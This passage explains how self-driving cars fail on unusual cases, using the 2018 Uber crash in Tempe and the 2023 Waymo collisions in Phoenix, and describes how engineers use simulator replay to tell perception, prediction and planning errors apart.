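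Grouping laser points could be a useful backup for a detector with a fixed list of classes, but the full procedure still missed more than half of those corner cases. Lidar also may not distinguish a harmless plastic bag from a rock, so a car that stopped for everything solid would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

### When the car detects the object and still crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path.

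Uber's developers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second, a delay meant to prevent unnecessary stops. The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road.

People and bicycles are both common, but the combination and the place were unusual. The car detected her in time but failed at classification, prediction and planning. A recall score that ignored class names would have counted her as detected.

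In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. Waymo recalled its software in February 2024 and attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. More training pictures of pickups would probably not have prevented the collisions, because the problem was the unusual way this one was moving.

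Engineers can separate these kinds of failure by replaying a recording in a simulator and giving the planning software the correct position and name of every object. If the simulated car avoids the collision, the mistake was in perception. If it still crashes, they can also supply the objects' true future paths, which shows whether the mistake was in prediction or in planning.
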